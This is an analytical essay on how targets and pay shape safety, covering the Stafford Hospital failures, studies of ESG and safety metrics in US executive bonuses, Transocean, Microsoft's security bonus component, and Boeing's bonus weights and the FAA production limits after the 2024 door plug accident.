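
Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received appalling care. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, mainly blamed the board of the trust that ran the hospital. Francis attributed the failure partly to the board's focus on waiting-time targets, balancing the books and becoming a foundation trust. Foundation trusts have more independence from government, and applicants had to satisfy the regulator, Monitor, that their finances were sound.

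The trust forecast a deficit of £10 million for 2006–07 unless it cut spending. It planned savings of 8%, the most of any trust in the region, where the average was 5%. To decide how many jobs to cut, managers divided the amount they needed to save by the average cost of an employee, which gave 170 full-time posts. "It was as crude and unscientific as that," the finance director told the inquiry. The trust already had about 200 vacancies, so it was planning to run with roughly 370 fewer staff than its staffing plan required.

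No one had worked out beforehand how many nurses the wards needed. At a board meeting in April 2006, a member of the public questioned the claim that patients wouldn't suffer. The chair replied that the trust was taking the matter seriously. The director of nursing was there but didn't mention that nobody had assessed the risks, and the other directors didn't ask.

The directors had good reason to worry about money. Peter Bell, a non-executive director, recalled that the board of a nearby trust had just left over its finances. He said it was unacceptable not to balance the books. Regional officials told trusts to protect clinical services while saving money, but Karen Morrey, who gave evidence about the regional health authority, didn't think the authority emphasized this much. The trust had systems for rating both clinical and financial risks. Francis found plenty of evidence that managers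 used the financial ratings and almost none that they used the clinical ones.

By November 2006 the number of funded posts had fallen by about 10%, and the chief executive, Martin Yeates, was forecasting a surplus. Yeates told the regional authority that the trust's performance was exemplary.

The trust did have a number that could have prompted doubts. The hospital standardised mortality ratio compares the deaths in a hospital with those expected from the age, illnesses and other characteristics of its patients. A ratio of 100 is average. One calculation for 2005–06 gave the trust 878 deaths against 698.6 expected:

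100 × 878 ÷ 698.6 = 126

The trust had paid for software that tracked this ratio each month. Staff opened it 52 times in March 2006, while they were learning to use it, but averaged only eight times a month over the period to March 2008.

In April 2007 the software's supplier, Dr Foster Intelligence, published a ratio of 127 for the trust, the fourth worst in the country. A high ratio doesn't prove that care is poor or show how many deaths were avoidable. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between performance indicators that work like dials and those that work like tin openers, which only show where to investigate, and the mortality ratio is the second kind.

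Managers at the trust suspected that staff had recorded, or "coded", patients' illnesses badly, which would make the expected number of deaths too low. They reviewed the notes of nine patients recorded as dying after fainting and six recorded as dying after abdominal pain, and changed the diagnosis in 12 of the 15 cases. They didn't check whether these patients had received proper treatment.

Suspicion of the number was understandable. Two months earlier, Dr Foster had led the trust to expect 114, and the figure jumped partly because the company had updated the national average and changed its method. It later apologized to the trust for how it had handled this. The Department of Health was also warning against judging safety by one measure, and six of the ten worst-ranked trusts were in the same region. Francis, too, worried about inconsistent coding. After his first inquiry, he called for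 an independent public source of hospital statistics, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010).

None of this justified failing to ask the clinical question, and the board was falsely reassured on that point. In June 2007 Helen Moss, the new director of nursing, presented a report on the trust's crude death rate, which is deaths as a share of admissions. The report put the rate at 1.5% for 2005–06 and 1.3% for 2006–07, compared with a national range of 1.5% to 3%. It concluded that there were "no obvious major underlying problems" with overall mortality, and the board's minutes repeated the conclusion.

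A crude death rate can't support that claim, because a hospital that admits many healthy people for minor operations will have a low rate even if far too many of its emergency patients die. The statistician Brian Jarman later calculated that the trust's death rate for emergency and other unplanned admissions had been 9% above the national average in 2005–06 and 30% above it in 2006–07. He also thought the 1.3% should have been 1.9%.

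In July, Yeates told the regional authority that Dr Foster had confirmed the trust's mortality was low by national standards. The company had supplied the crude figures Yeates asked for but had not confirmed this, although it also didn't clearly warn the trust against taking reassurance from them. Francis attributed the claim to misunderstanding rather than dishonesty. From then on, the trust told others that it had no problem with mortality.

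The regional authority accepted the trust's account, although in June it had rated the trust red for quality and safety. It also commissioned academics to study the mortality ratio, mainly to look for faults in the data and method. Francis wrote that the owner of a nuclear power station who heard of a possible radiation leak would check the plant before questioning the informant. When the authority backed the trust's application for foundation status, it didn't mention the ratio.

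Moss had recognised by March 2007 that the hospital had too few nurses, and proposed a review the next month. The board received the review in March 2008, a month after the trust became a foundation trust and too late to affect the application. The review found that the hospital was about 120 nurses short, nearly 13% of the nursing workforce. Moss told the inquiry that discussions with Yeates had given the impression there was no hurry, because fixing the shortage would be expensive. Francis found too little evidence that anyone had deliberately held the report back until after the application, but he had little doubt that progress was slow because the board wanted to keep its finances in order.

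Filling the gap would have cost more than £3.2 million, and the review recommended spending £1.7 million immediately. The board approved £1.15 million, then another £0.7 million in May. The trust didn't reach the recommended number of nurses until about 2011.

The mortality ratio eventually helped expose what had happened, but Francis gave most of the credit to a group of patients and relatives who kept complaining. A national regulator, the Healthcare Commission, investigated and published its findings in March 2009. Making the improvements it called for used up the trust's £0.7 million surplus at once, and by October the trust expected a £7.1 million deficit. Francis thought the later deficits were a sign that the hospital could never have provided acceptable care on the budget its board had been proud of meeting.

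## Safety and ESG targets in executive pay

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose more about executive bonuses than nonprofit hospitals, which can keep the terms of a chief executive's bonus vague. Before each annual meeting, listed companies send shareholders a proxy statement that explains how the board set top executives' pay. Researchers have used these statements to check how often executives meet their safety targets and how much pay depends on those targets. Most of this research treats safety as one part of ESG (environmental, social and governance matters), alongside goals such as lower carbon emissions and a more diverse workforce.

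### From target to payout

An executive at a large American company usually receives a salary, an annual cash bonus and a long-term award of shares. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, give an example of how an ESG target enters the bonus. An executive has a target bonus of $2 million. ESG carries a weight of 20%, split equally between an emissions goal and a diversity goal. The executive exactly meets the emissions goal, which scores 1.0, and beats the diversity goal by half, which scores 1.5. The ESG part of the bonus is then

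0.2 × (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.5) × $2 million = $500,000

Meeting both goals exactly would have earned $400,000. Most plans also set a threshold, below which a measure pays nothing, and a maximum.

Some companies use a modifier instead. They work out the bonus from financial results and then raise or lower it by up to, say, 10% for ESG performance. Others let the board's pay committee judge an executive's ESG record as a whole.

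In a long-term award, a company typically promises an executive shares after three years if the company meets certain conditions. Most conditions concern shareholder returns or earnings, but a safety target can be one of them. Companies often add shares that the executive earns just by staying, and a safety target doesn't affect those.

Badawi and Bartlett read the 2023 proxy statements of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found ESG targets at 315 firms, or 63%. Of these, 304 used them in the annual bonus and only 48 in long-term awards. The targets' average weight in the annual bonus was about 15%, but the bonus made up only 18% of a chief executive's target pay, while long-term awards made up 72%. The ESG targets in the bonus therefore determined about 2.5% of the chief executive's pay. For someone with target pay of $15 million, that is $375,000, and safety would usually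 account for only some of it.

### Targets that executives rarely miss

Badawi and Bartlett also recorded whether executives met the targets for their annual bonuses. They could classify the ESG results at 247 firms and the financial results at 479.

| Result | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 188 firms (76%) | 212 firms (44%) |
| Missed some | 53 firms (21%) | 160 firms (33%) |
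| Missed all | 6 firms (2%) | 107 firms (22%) |

Badawi and Bartlett tested whether the firms that met every target were simply very good at ESG. If they were, the two reasoned, they should have had high scores from ESG rating agencies beforehand or rising scores afterwards. They found no link with earlier scores. Between 2021 and 2023, these firms' ratings from three agencies mostly improved no more than those of other firms. The exception was a rise in the London Stock Exchange Group's ratings in one comparison, and it was smaller than the rise for firms that merely had an ESG target.

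The other possibility is that weak boards let executives have easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett found no evidence of this at firms where the chief executive holds a lot of voting power, or where company rules protect managers from takeovers and shareholder challenges. But firms that met every ESG target tended to face more opposition in shareholders' advisory vote on executive pay. An extra 10 percentage points of votes against was associated with a rise of about 4 points in the likelihood of having met them all. There was no such link for financial targets.

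Badawi and Bartlett favour the weak-governance explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of their three governance measures didn't support it, and shareholders can dislike a pay plan for reasons unrelated to ESG. In preliminary results that Badawi and Bartlett (2025) presented under the same title, about 24% of 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500 used ESG targets, and executives met them less often. Financially distressed firms were more likely to use such targets but less likely to pay out on them, which seems inconsistent with using the targets to inflate pay.

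Boards may also have an innocent, if unhelpful, reason to set easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett point out in a summary of their paper that missing an ESG target can suggest to outsiders that managers don't care about the subject. Announcing a missed safety target may therefore raise questions about a board's values that a missed profit target would not.

The pay consultancy WTW reached a milder conclusion about how demanding the targets are after comparing average payouts at 871 companies (Summers, Hultgren and Ganu, 2025, *ESG metrics and executive pay*). In North American annual bonuses, payouts averaged 123% of target for ESG metrics and 113% for financial metrics. In European bonuses, and in long-term awards on both continents, the two averages were within four percentage points of each other.

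But metrics with similar average payouts can create very different incentives. A metric that pays 200% one year and nothing the next has the same average as one that pays 100% every year, but only the first puts much of an executive's pay at risk. Other metrics and ESG metrics in Europe seem to differ in roughly this way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* describes a study of 674 executives at 73 large European firms. ESG metrics whose weight the board had fixed in advance explained 1% of the variation in annual bonuses, while other metrics with fixed weights explained 87%.

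Executives usually meet their ESG targets easily, but safety targets are a partial exception. Executives at 59 S&P 500 firms missed at least one ESG target, and at 30 of these firms they missed a safety target. Badawi and Bartlett think this is because companies usually measure safety by an injury rate that they already have to report to the federal workplace regulator. The oil and gas producer EOG Resources, for example, beat its targets for emissions, gas capture and oil spills but had to disclose that it had missed its injury target. The food company Mondelez, by contrast, reported being "at expected progress" on women in leadership without disclosing the target. Injury counts also rise and fall by chance, so some firms may have missed their safety targets because of bad luck rather than because the board set ambitious ones.

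### Evidence that targets change results

Some ESG targets may still change what companies do, even if most are easy to meet. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) followed 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. When companies tied executive pay to a carbon metric, their direct carbon emissions fell relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected. ESG metrics on other subjects had no detectable link with emissions. ESG ratings from two of three agencies improved when companies tied pay to ESG metrics, but financial performance did not. Cohen and colleagues caution that these results are not statistically strong.

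The design of a target seems to matter as well as what it measures. In *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) read the pay disclosures of American companies from 2006 to 2021. They call a scheme explicit if it has at least one numerical target and a fixed formula linking the result to pay. At Astec Industries, a manufacturer, 15% of the annual bonus depended on having fewer than 1.26 work-related injuries per 100 full-time workers. They call all other schemes implicit, such as Apple's, which allowed the pay committee to adjust bonuses by up to 10% for ESG performance.

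Firms with explicit emissions targets had a direct emission intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, 41% below the sample average. Firms with implicit emissions targets did no better than firms with none. Injury rates followed the same pattern, although injury data were available for less than 5% of the sample. For goals that are hard to measure, such as community engagement, both explicit and implicit targets were associated with better ratings.

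Explicit targets were also harder to meet. In 2021, among firms that reported their results, 61.6% of those with explicit schemes met every target, compared with 84.9% of those with implicit schemes. Chief executives earned about 6% more at firms that used implicit schemes for hard-to-measure goals, and no difference in performance explained the gap.

These findings are all correlations, because no board adopted its targets at random. An electricity company that has already decided to close its coal plants, for example, may add an emissions target because it knows it will meet it. Michaely and colleagues found that firms' general environmental and social scores rose only after they introduced ESG-linked pay, which makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Too few firms had emissions or injury targets to check those separately. A company can also reduce its own emissions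 by buying what it used to make, and Michaely and colleagues cite a study that found more of this outsourcing at firms with climate-linked pay.

There is direct evidence that some boards choose targets their companies are already good at. In *Beyond ESG*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2024) classified the pay metrics of 10,636 companies around the world and found that firms tended to emphasize environmental and social metrics in areas where they had recently performed well. Meeting those metrics added little to pay. Gantchev and colleagues think boards mainly use them to explain pay and strategy to shareholders, who were more likely to approve pay plans with more metrics.

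Gómez (2025), in *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives*, is more optimistic. Gómez and three colleagues studied how the rest of the pay package changed when a firm added an ESG metric, using data on more than 5,500 executives at 735 American firms. Before firms added the metric, a 5% rise in the share price increased the average executive's performance pay by about $100,000, and afterwards the same rise increased it by about $80,000.

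Gómez interprets this 20% fall as efficient design. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can't measure one task well should weaken the reward for tasks that compete with it. Consistent with this, financial incentives fell when the new ESG metric was hard to measure, didn't change detectably when it was easy to measure, and rose again when firms removed ESG metrics. Total pay stayed about the same, so executives don't seem to have used the new metrics to get a raise.

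But the same figures also fit a less flattering explanation, that ESG targets make executives' income more secure. If executives nearly always meet these targets, moving part of their pay from financial results to ESG lowers their risk, which leaves them better off even if their average pay stays the same. The benefit to ESG was also small. Gómez reports that the fall in financial incentives went with an ESG rating 0.3 points higher, when the average was 60. However, Gantchev and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that ESG metrics had little effect on how closely pay followed share prices or earnings.

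In 2010, Transocean had a numerical safety target, a standard measure and a fixed formula, which a board that read this research would probably choose.

### Transocean's 2010 bonus

After the Deepwater Horizon deaths, Transocean's pay committee lowered that year's safety score to 67.4%. Cash flow carried half the weight, and safety and all other measures a quarter each, so the bonus was

0.50 × 0% + 0.25 × 67.4% + 0.25 × 111.8% = 44.8% of target

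(The 111.8% for the other measures follows from the total.) Safety contributed 16.9 of the 44.8 points, so even after the committee stepped in, more than a third of the executives' bonus for 2010 rewarded safety. Without the committee's intervention, safety would have made up about half of a larger bonus.

The arithmetic of injury rates helps explain how this could happen. Companies commonly calculate the rate as

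injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Suppose a drilling company has 18,000 workers, who put in 36 million hours and suffer 144 recordable injuries. Its rate is 0.80. If an explosion kills 11 more workers, the rate rises only to 0.86, because each death counts as one case. If the company also prevents 20 cut hands and twisted ankles on its other rigs, the rate falls to 0.75, so its injury rate improves in the year of its worst disaster.

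The more serious weakness of injury statistics, including severity indexes like Transocean's, is that they give little warning of a blowout, in which high-pressure oil or gas escapes from a well. Everyday injuries and blowouts mostly have different causes. Guardrails, gloves and tidy decks can prevent many falls and hand injuries, but a blowout occurs when several barriers fail, such as the cement, the heavy drilling fluid and the emergency valves. Bad cement or a valve overdue for repair may not injure anyone until the other barriers fail too.

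Blowouts are also rare. Suppose that neglected maintenance raises the chance of a blowout somewhere in a company's fleet from 1% a year to 5%. There will still be no blowout in 19 years out of 20, and the injury rate in those years will look the same as before. An executive who saved money by neglecting maintenance could expect to collect the full safety bonus in most of those years, plus whatever the savings added to the financial score.

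A bonus could instead depend on overdue repairs to critical equipment, failed pressure tests or unexpected flows of gas into a well. These are frequent enough to measure and much closer than injuries to the causes of a blowout. But they are less standardized than injuries, and the managers whose bonuses depend on them may control the records. Injury counts are the easiest safety measure for outsiders to check, but they are a poor guide to the accidents that kill the most people at once. Michaely and colleagues' results support explicit targets for injuries, but they can't show whether such targets make a blowout less likely.

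### Microsoft's security component

Serious security breaches at software companies pose a similar problem because they are rare and their causes may build up for years without harming anyone. Microsoft has tried to account for this risk in executive pay by using its board's judgment rather than a formula.

Microsoft's earlier experience with targets scored by the board's judgment was not encouraging. In fiscal 2022, according to Badawi and Bartlett, 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board awarded 165% of that part, or about $1.24 million, although the share of employees from each minority group it cited had risen by no more than one percentage point. The next year it awarded 110%, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees."

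In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. A federal review board concluded in spring 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had already started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative (*Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*). In May 2024 the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. The rest of the bonus would still depend mainly on financial results.

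The clearest financial consequence came before that rule took effect. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and the pay committee cut it to $5.2 million, about half what it would have been. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. As with Transocean's 2010 override, a committee responded to a disaster by reducing the bonus, but the reduction was small compared with the rest of Nadella's pay or, in Transocean's case, with the effect of the financial results.

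In fiscal 2025, the first full year of the security component, Nadella's pay rose again, to $96.5 million. Windows Central reported that the pay committee praised the leadership team for driving growth "through innovation, security, and quality." Outsiders can't tell from such praise whether the products became more secure, or how much a bad year for security would have reduced executives' pay.

Using judgment is still reasonable, because a formula that counted breaches would have the same flaw as Transocean's injury rate, and one that counted completed security tasks would encourage staff to close easy tasks first. A committee can ask whether the company fixed the weaknesses that matter, but it can also be generous, as Microsoft's was about culture. Publishing the security milestones and the committee's score for each would make it easier to tell whether a score was deserved or generous.

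### Cuts and new names in 2025 and 2026

ESG targets were close to their peak when political opposition to them grew. Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*, found such targets at more than three-quarters of S&P 500 companies in 2024 disclosures, up from two-thirds in 2021. (Their count is higher than Badawi and Bartlett's, probably because they used a broader definition.) A year later, WTW still found at least one ESG metric at three-quarters of S&P 500 companies, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative.

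Companies dropped targets for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) much faster. The share of S&P 500 companies using them fell from 55% to 34% in a year, according to WTW figures cited in 401(k) Specialist's *Businesses Integrate ESG Metrics, Avoid DEI in Incentive Plans*. *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics* (Kerber, 2025) reports that the consultancy Farient Advisors, which evidently counted differently, found 57% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. In Europe the share fell only from 59% to 56%, although WTW's *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continue* (2026) reports that another 18% of European companies planned to remove DEI metrics.

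Pressure from the Trump administration and conservative activists explains much of the American decline. NLPC, a campaign group, took credit in *#WeToldYouSo (and #Winning)* for persuading PepsiCo and Mastercard to drop their diversity goals. There is little sign that companies dropped these targets because they had studied them and found they didn't work.

Some companies have renamed DEI or ESG goals instead of removing them. Pearl Meyer's *Security, DEI And Tariffs* (2026) reviewed 37 S&P 500 companies that filed proxy statements by early February 2026 and found that 14% had removed a DEI or ESG goal, 36% had relabelled one, and 6% had kept a diversity goal. One company changed "Diversity & Inclusion" to "Talent Strategy." The sample is small, and 6% is only about two companies, but The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* (2025) also reported that firms were recasting diversity incentives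 as broader goals for developing and engaging staff. If the weight and scoring method stay the same, a new name may make little difference to what the executive is paid to do.

Among the largest companies, the cuts continued into 2026 and extended beyond diversity. *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* (proxypro, 2026) examined 80 of the S&P 100 companies and found a net loss of 10 sustainability metrics, with no company adding one. RTX, a defence and aerospace company, cut the number of metrics in its annual bonus from six to two, both financial, and dropped greenhouse gas emissions, water use, and employee retention and representation. Coca-Cola moved the weight of its sustainability metrics to revenue, earnings per share and cash flow. The count may have recorded some renamed goals as removals because it relied on keywords.

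Airbnb removed all its "stakeholder" metrics for 2026 after its executives scored 100% in every category the year before. Because everyone got full marks, the metrics did little to change anyone's pay, and removing them may have had little effect on incentives. The loss of RTX's emissions and water metrics may be greater, because a company can measure these outcomes and an explicit target might improve them.

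Hodgson and Jones found in *What Companies Reward* that just over half of S&P 500 companies still combined financial and non-financial metrics in annual bonuses in 2025. The financial metrics typically carried about 70% of the weight. Over the three years they studied, broad ESG labels, environmental metrics and workforce metrics became less common, while governance metrics, social metrics and board discretion became more common. Energy companies and utilities gave non-financial metrics more than a third of the weight, often for safety, environmental performance and reliability of supply.

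## Boeing: bonuses and production limits

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. In response, the company more than doubled the weight of safety and quality in the bonuses of its commercial airplane staff, but it reversed the change a year later. Over the same period the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month and tied increases to six measures of the factory's condition. The case shows how a bonus weighting and a conditional production limit worked at one company after one accident.

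### The door plug accident

A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit an airline doesn't need. On January 5, 2024, one came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 and the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The crew landed the plane safely, according to Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*. Four bolts should have held the plug in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, determined that the plane had left the factory without them, CNN reported.

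The investigators traced the missing bolts to a repair. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with damaged rivets near the plug, and Boeing's workers opened the plug in September 2023 so that Spirit's staff could reach the rivets. Boeing's procedure required workers to record the removal, which would have prompted an inspection afterwards, but no one recorded it or put the bolts back.

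In its 2025 final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow this procedure. It also named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with the procedure.

### Bonus weights from 2023 to 2026

Boeing's annual bonus plan covers more than 100,000 employees as well as its top executives. The table shows the weights for the commercial airplane unit, which builds the 737.

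| Year | Financial weight | Other weight | Score, as % of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25%: product safety, quality, employee safety, climate, diversity | 72% |
| 2024 | 40% | 60%: safety and quality only | 0% |
| 2025 | 80% | 20%: safety, quality and programme execution | 131% (whole company) |
| 2026 | 80% | 20%: same structure | Not yet known |

The old formula did little to reflect manufacturing failures, since the unit scored above its operational target for 2023, the year the plane left the factory without its bolts. According to Boeing's *2024 Investor Update* (2024), the unit's 72% consisted of 39 points for financial results and 33 points for operations. Operations had a weight of 25%, so the operational score was 33 ÷ 0.25, or about 132% of target.

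Climate and diversity goals also counted towards that score, so the quality results may have been worse than the score suggests. Boeing said it reviewed the plan in January 2024 because of the accident and the company's product safety performance in 2023. Dave Calhoun, then chief executive, declined to be considered for a 2023 bonus.

For 2024 Boeing raised the unit's operational weight to 60% and dropped climate and diversity. Stephanie Pope, then chief operating officer, told employees the aim was to deliver a safe, high-quality product, CNN reported. The new goals included less rework, fewer unfinished jobs passed down the line and fewer employee injuries. They also included delivering 737s that Boeing had built before 2023 and kept in storage. Those planes needed work before customers could take them, so finishing them was partly a quality goal, but delivering them also brought in cash.

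In Boeing's defence and services units, operational measures still counted for 25% of the score, but they now covered only safety and quality. Head-office staff received the average of the three units' scores, so safety and quality determined about 37% of theirs.

Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) disclosed that the commercial airplane unit then scored zero for 2024. Staff therefore earned nothing for the safety and quality goals either. But the defence unit also scored zero, with a much lower weight on safety, so the result doesn't show that the new weights caused the commercial unit's zero. Pope, who took over the commercial airplane unit in March 2024, received a bonus of $87,213 for that year.

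In 2025 Boeing replaced the separate unit scores with a single score for the whole company. Catchpole (2025) reported that 80% of the new score was for financial performance and 20% was for progress on safety, quality and programme execution, which means reaching milestones such as getting a new model certified. For someone building 737s, the weight on safety and quality fell from 60% to an unstated part of that 20%.

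Boeing said a single score would unite the workforce, promote accountability and focus everyone on restoring trust. These reasons support having one score but don't explain why safety should count for less in it, since a company-wide score could have given safety 40%.

Boeing's *Proxy Statement* of March 2026 describes the first results. The score was 131% of target, and Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) gives the points for each part. Dividing the points by the weights gives

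0.4 × 190% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 200% + 0.2 × 75% = 131%

The bonus is calculated from free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and investing in it), earnings per share, revenue, and the safety and execution scorecard. The scorecard came in below target, but employees still received nearly a third more than their target bonus. They would have received 116% of target even if the scorecard result had been zero.

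Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, had a target bonus of $3 million and received $3.93 million. A zero on the scorecard would have reduced that to $3.48 million. At target, the scorecard was worth $600,000 to Ortberg, or 2.7% of his $22 million target pay package. ESG targets determine a similar share at the average large American company.

Safety may not have caused the below-target score, since the safety results that Boeing listed were all favourable. It had cut rework on the 737 and 787 by 30%, for instance, and its injury rate was 1.54 against a target of 1.6. The unfavourable results mostly concerned late certification of new models. But the board's pay committee set no weights within the scorecard and judged it as a whole, much as superiors did at the retail bank, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety results affected the score.

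The pay committee has stronger powers. It can multiply an executive's bonus by between zero and 120%, based partly on safety, though for 2025 it scored every top executive at 100%. It can also reclaim pay from an executive whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised a product's safety. Factory workers outside the main plan, including many union members, can earn separate bonuses based on safety and quality at their site. These bonuses may affect daily work more than a company-wide score does.

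### Whether the financial measures already cover safety

Boeing lists "first-time quality and safety" as a driver of all three financial measures. If that is right, the 80% also rewards safety, and the lower explicit weight matters less than it seems.

The shares that Boeing promised executives in 2023 offer some support for this. The number they received depended on free cash flow over three years. The target was $15.5 billion, but Boeing used up $11.8 billion, so the executives received no shares. The company attributed this mainly to the production slowdown after the door plug accident, a strike in 2024, and trouble with fixed-price development programmes. The accident therefore cost some executives far more by reducing free cash flow than a bad safety score could have.

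But the financial measure reflected the mistake only after the door plug came off. The workers who failed to record the plug's removal saved time that day, and if it had held, the mistake would never have shown up in the company's accounts. Financial results also depend on much besides safety. In 2025 they improved enough to push the bonus well above target, even though the safety and execution scorecard fell short.

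### Two safety tasks in the 2024 share awards

Boeing also put a gate into its long-term pay, but only for one year's awards. Dunshee (2024), in *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes*, reproduces the terms. Performance shares made up 55% of the 2024 awards, and the number an executive would receive depended on free cash flow from 2024 to 2026. Boeing then attached two tasks, both due by the end of 2024:

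- design a survey of how well employees had absorbed the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding hazards and dealing with them, and put it to the workforce
- set control limits for several aircraft programmes, including the 737, with rules for when a plane needs a safety risk assessment before it can move past a given point in production

The executives would lose a quarter of their performance shares if Boeing finished either task late but within 2025, and all of them if either task took longer. The board's Aerospace Safety Committee monitored progress, and the pay committee had to certify completion.

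Suppose the cash-flow result entitles an executive to 12,000 shares. Finishing a task in 2025 would cut this to 9,000, and finishing it in 2026 would cut it to zero, however much cash the company had generated. No result on the safety and execution scorecard could eliminate a bonus in this way. But the rule makes no difference if cash flow is so poor that the executive would receive no shares anyway, as happened with the 2023 awards.

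Boeing also only had to complete the tasks, whatever the results. It could have sent out the survey, received alarming answers and still met the condition. That seems reasonable for a one-year rule, since a company needs control limits before anyone can hold it to them, and a deadline is easy to check. The second task was probably more useful because it required Boeing to build a gate inside the factory.

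For 2025 Boeing replaced performance shares, the only awards the safety rule had covered, with stock options. It said its business was too uncertain to set realistic three-year financial goals. Performance shares returned in 2026 as 30% of long-term awards. Half of them depend on cash flow and half on how Boeing's shareholder returns compare with those of other large companies. Boeing described no safety condition for them, although it said shareholders had encouraged it to keep linking pay to safety.

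The board also cut the 2024 awards by about 22%, to match the fall in Boeing's share price between the accident and the date of the awards. Calhoun's award fell from $17 million to about $13.25 million. The penalty was substantial, but its size was based on investors' reaction rather than on any safety metric.

### The production cap and the six indicators

After the accident the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX, the current version of the plane, at 38 a month. It agreed to 42 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The difference between 38 and 47 a month is 108 planes a year. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, puts the backlog at 4,870 planes, which would take about 10.7 years to build at 38 a month and 8.6 years at 47.

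In 2024, Boeing developed six indicators with the FAA to judge whether its factory could safely increase production. Boeing defines them on its safety page as follows.

| Indicator | What Boeing measures |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff whom Boeing considers proficient in core skills |
| Notice of escape rework hours | Time spent correcting faulty work that came from suppliers or Boeing's own parts factories |
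| Supplier shortages | Parts missing per day from the same sources |
| Rework hours per airplane | Time spent redoing work in final assembly |
| Travelers at factory rollout | Jobs still unfinished when a plane leaves final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Quality defects that got past earlier checks, per plane, found before delivery |

The process begins inside Boeing, which sets control limits for the indicators. If an indicator goes outside its limit, the company has to look for the cause and correct it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit for unfinished jobs is ten per plane and the average climbs from six to twelve as the line speeds up. Boeing would have to assess the risk and act on it, and would have a poor case for raising production further.

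When the indicators have been stable, Boeing reviews whether the factory is ready for a higher rate, and FAA inspectors examine the production lines before the agency decides. Boeing told investors that staying within the limits led the FAA to agree to a higher rate in late 2025.

Boeing also has a smaller check on the factory floor. Before a plane moves to the next position on the line, staff assess whether moving it with unfinished work would create a hazard. Boeing says it had assessed more than 10,000 such moves by July 2026.

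More deliveries bring in more revenue and cash, which carry 60% of the bonus weight. If the cap lets Boeing raise production only while the six indicators stay within limits, executives also need good indicators to earn the financial part of their bonus. This arrangement fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that an employer can restrict what people do instead of paying them for safety, although Boeing hasn't given that argument as a reason for lowering the safety weight.

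The cap is also outside Boeing's control. Its directors can decide that a weak scorecard shouldn't reduce bonuses much, but they can't build a 48th plane without the FAA's approval.

It is harder to show that the cap held production back. Boeing itself slowed the line after the accident, a strike then stopped it in the autumn of 2024, and output didn't return to 38 a month until around the middle of 2025. For most of the cap's first 21 months, Boeing couldn't have built more planes even without it.

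### Safety and output on the same dial

The indicators are closer to the cause of the door plug accident than an injury rate would be. Faulty work from a supplier had to be repaired in Boeing's factory, and someone opened the plug to make the repair. Fewer defects and less rework mean fewer occasions for that sort of mistake.

Any manufacturer would also want to improve these measures for commercial reasons. Rework costs money, missing parts hold up the line, and customers don't pay for unfinished planes. In terms of the earlier model, safety and output help each other here, at least over a year or so. That makes the gate easier to respect, and probably more durable, but it also makes Boeing's compliance weak evidence of what would happen if safety and output conflicted. They can still conflict in the short run, as when a supervisor has to choose between holding a plane for a missing part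 and sending it on.

The indicators also depend on what people record. Boeing had a record of the rivet repair but not of the opening of the plug. An unrecorded job isn't counted as unfinished work, so a factory that skipped its paperwork could report better numbers than one that followed the rules. Boeing has introduced random audits of documented removals, which can show whether workers complete the records properly but are less likely to reveal a removal that nobody documented. Boeing's *CASO Report 2025* (2025) describes unannounced quality audits at five sites, which are more likely to find such a removal because they check the planes against their technical requirements.

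None of the six indicators covers design, so a factory could do well on all of them while building a plane with a design flaw. CNN attributes the two earlier fatal crashes of the 737 MAX to such a flaw.

Outsiders have trouble checking the numbers. Boeing's safety page defines the indicators but gives neither the limits nor the monthly values. The figures the company publishes are hard to reconcile. In the 2026 proxy statement, the pay committee wrote that Boeing had reduced rework across its airplane programmes by 60%. About three weeks later, the investor update reported a 30% reduction for the 737 and 787 and gave 60% as the average reduction in unfinished work. The two documents may be describing different programmes or periods.

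### The regulator behind the gate

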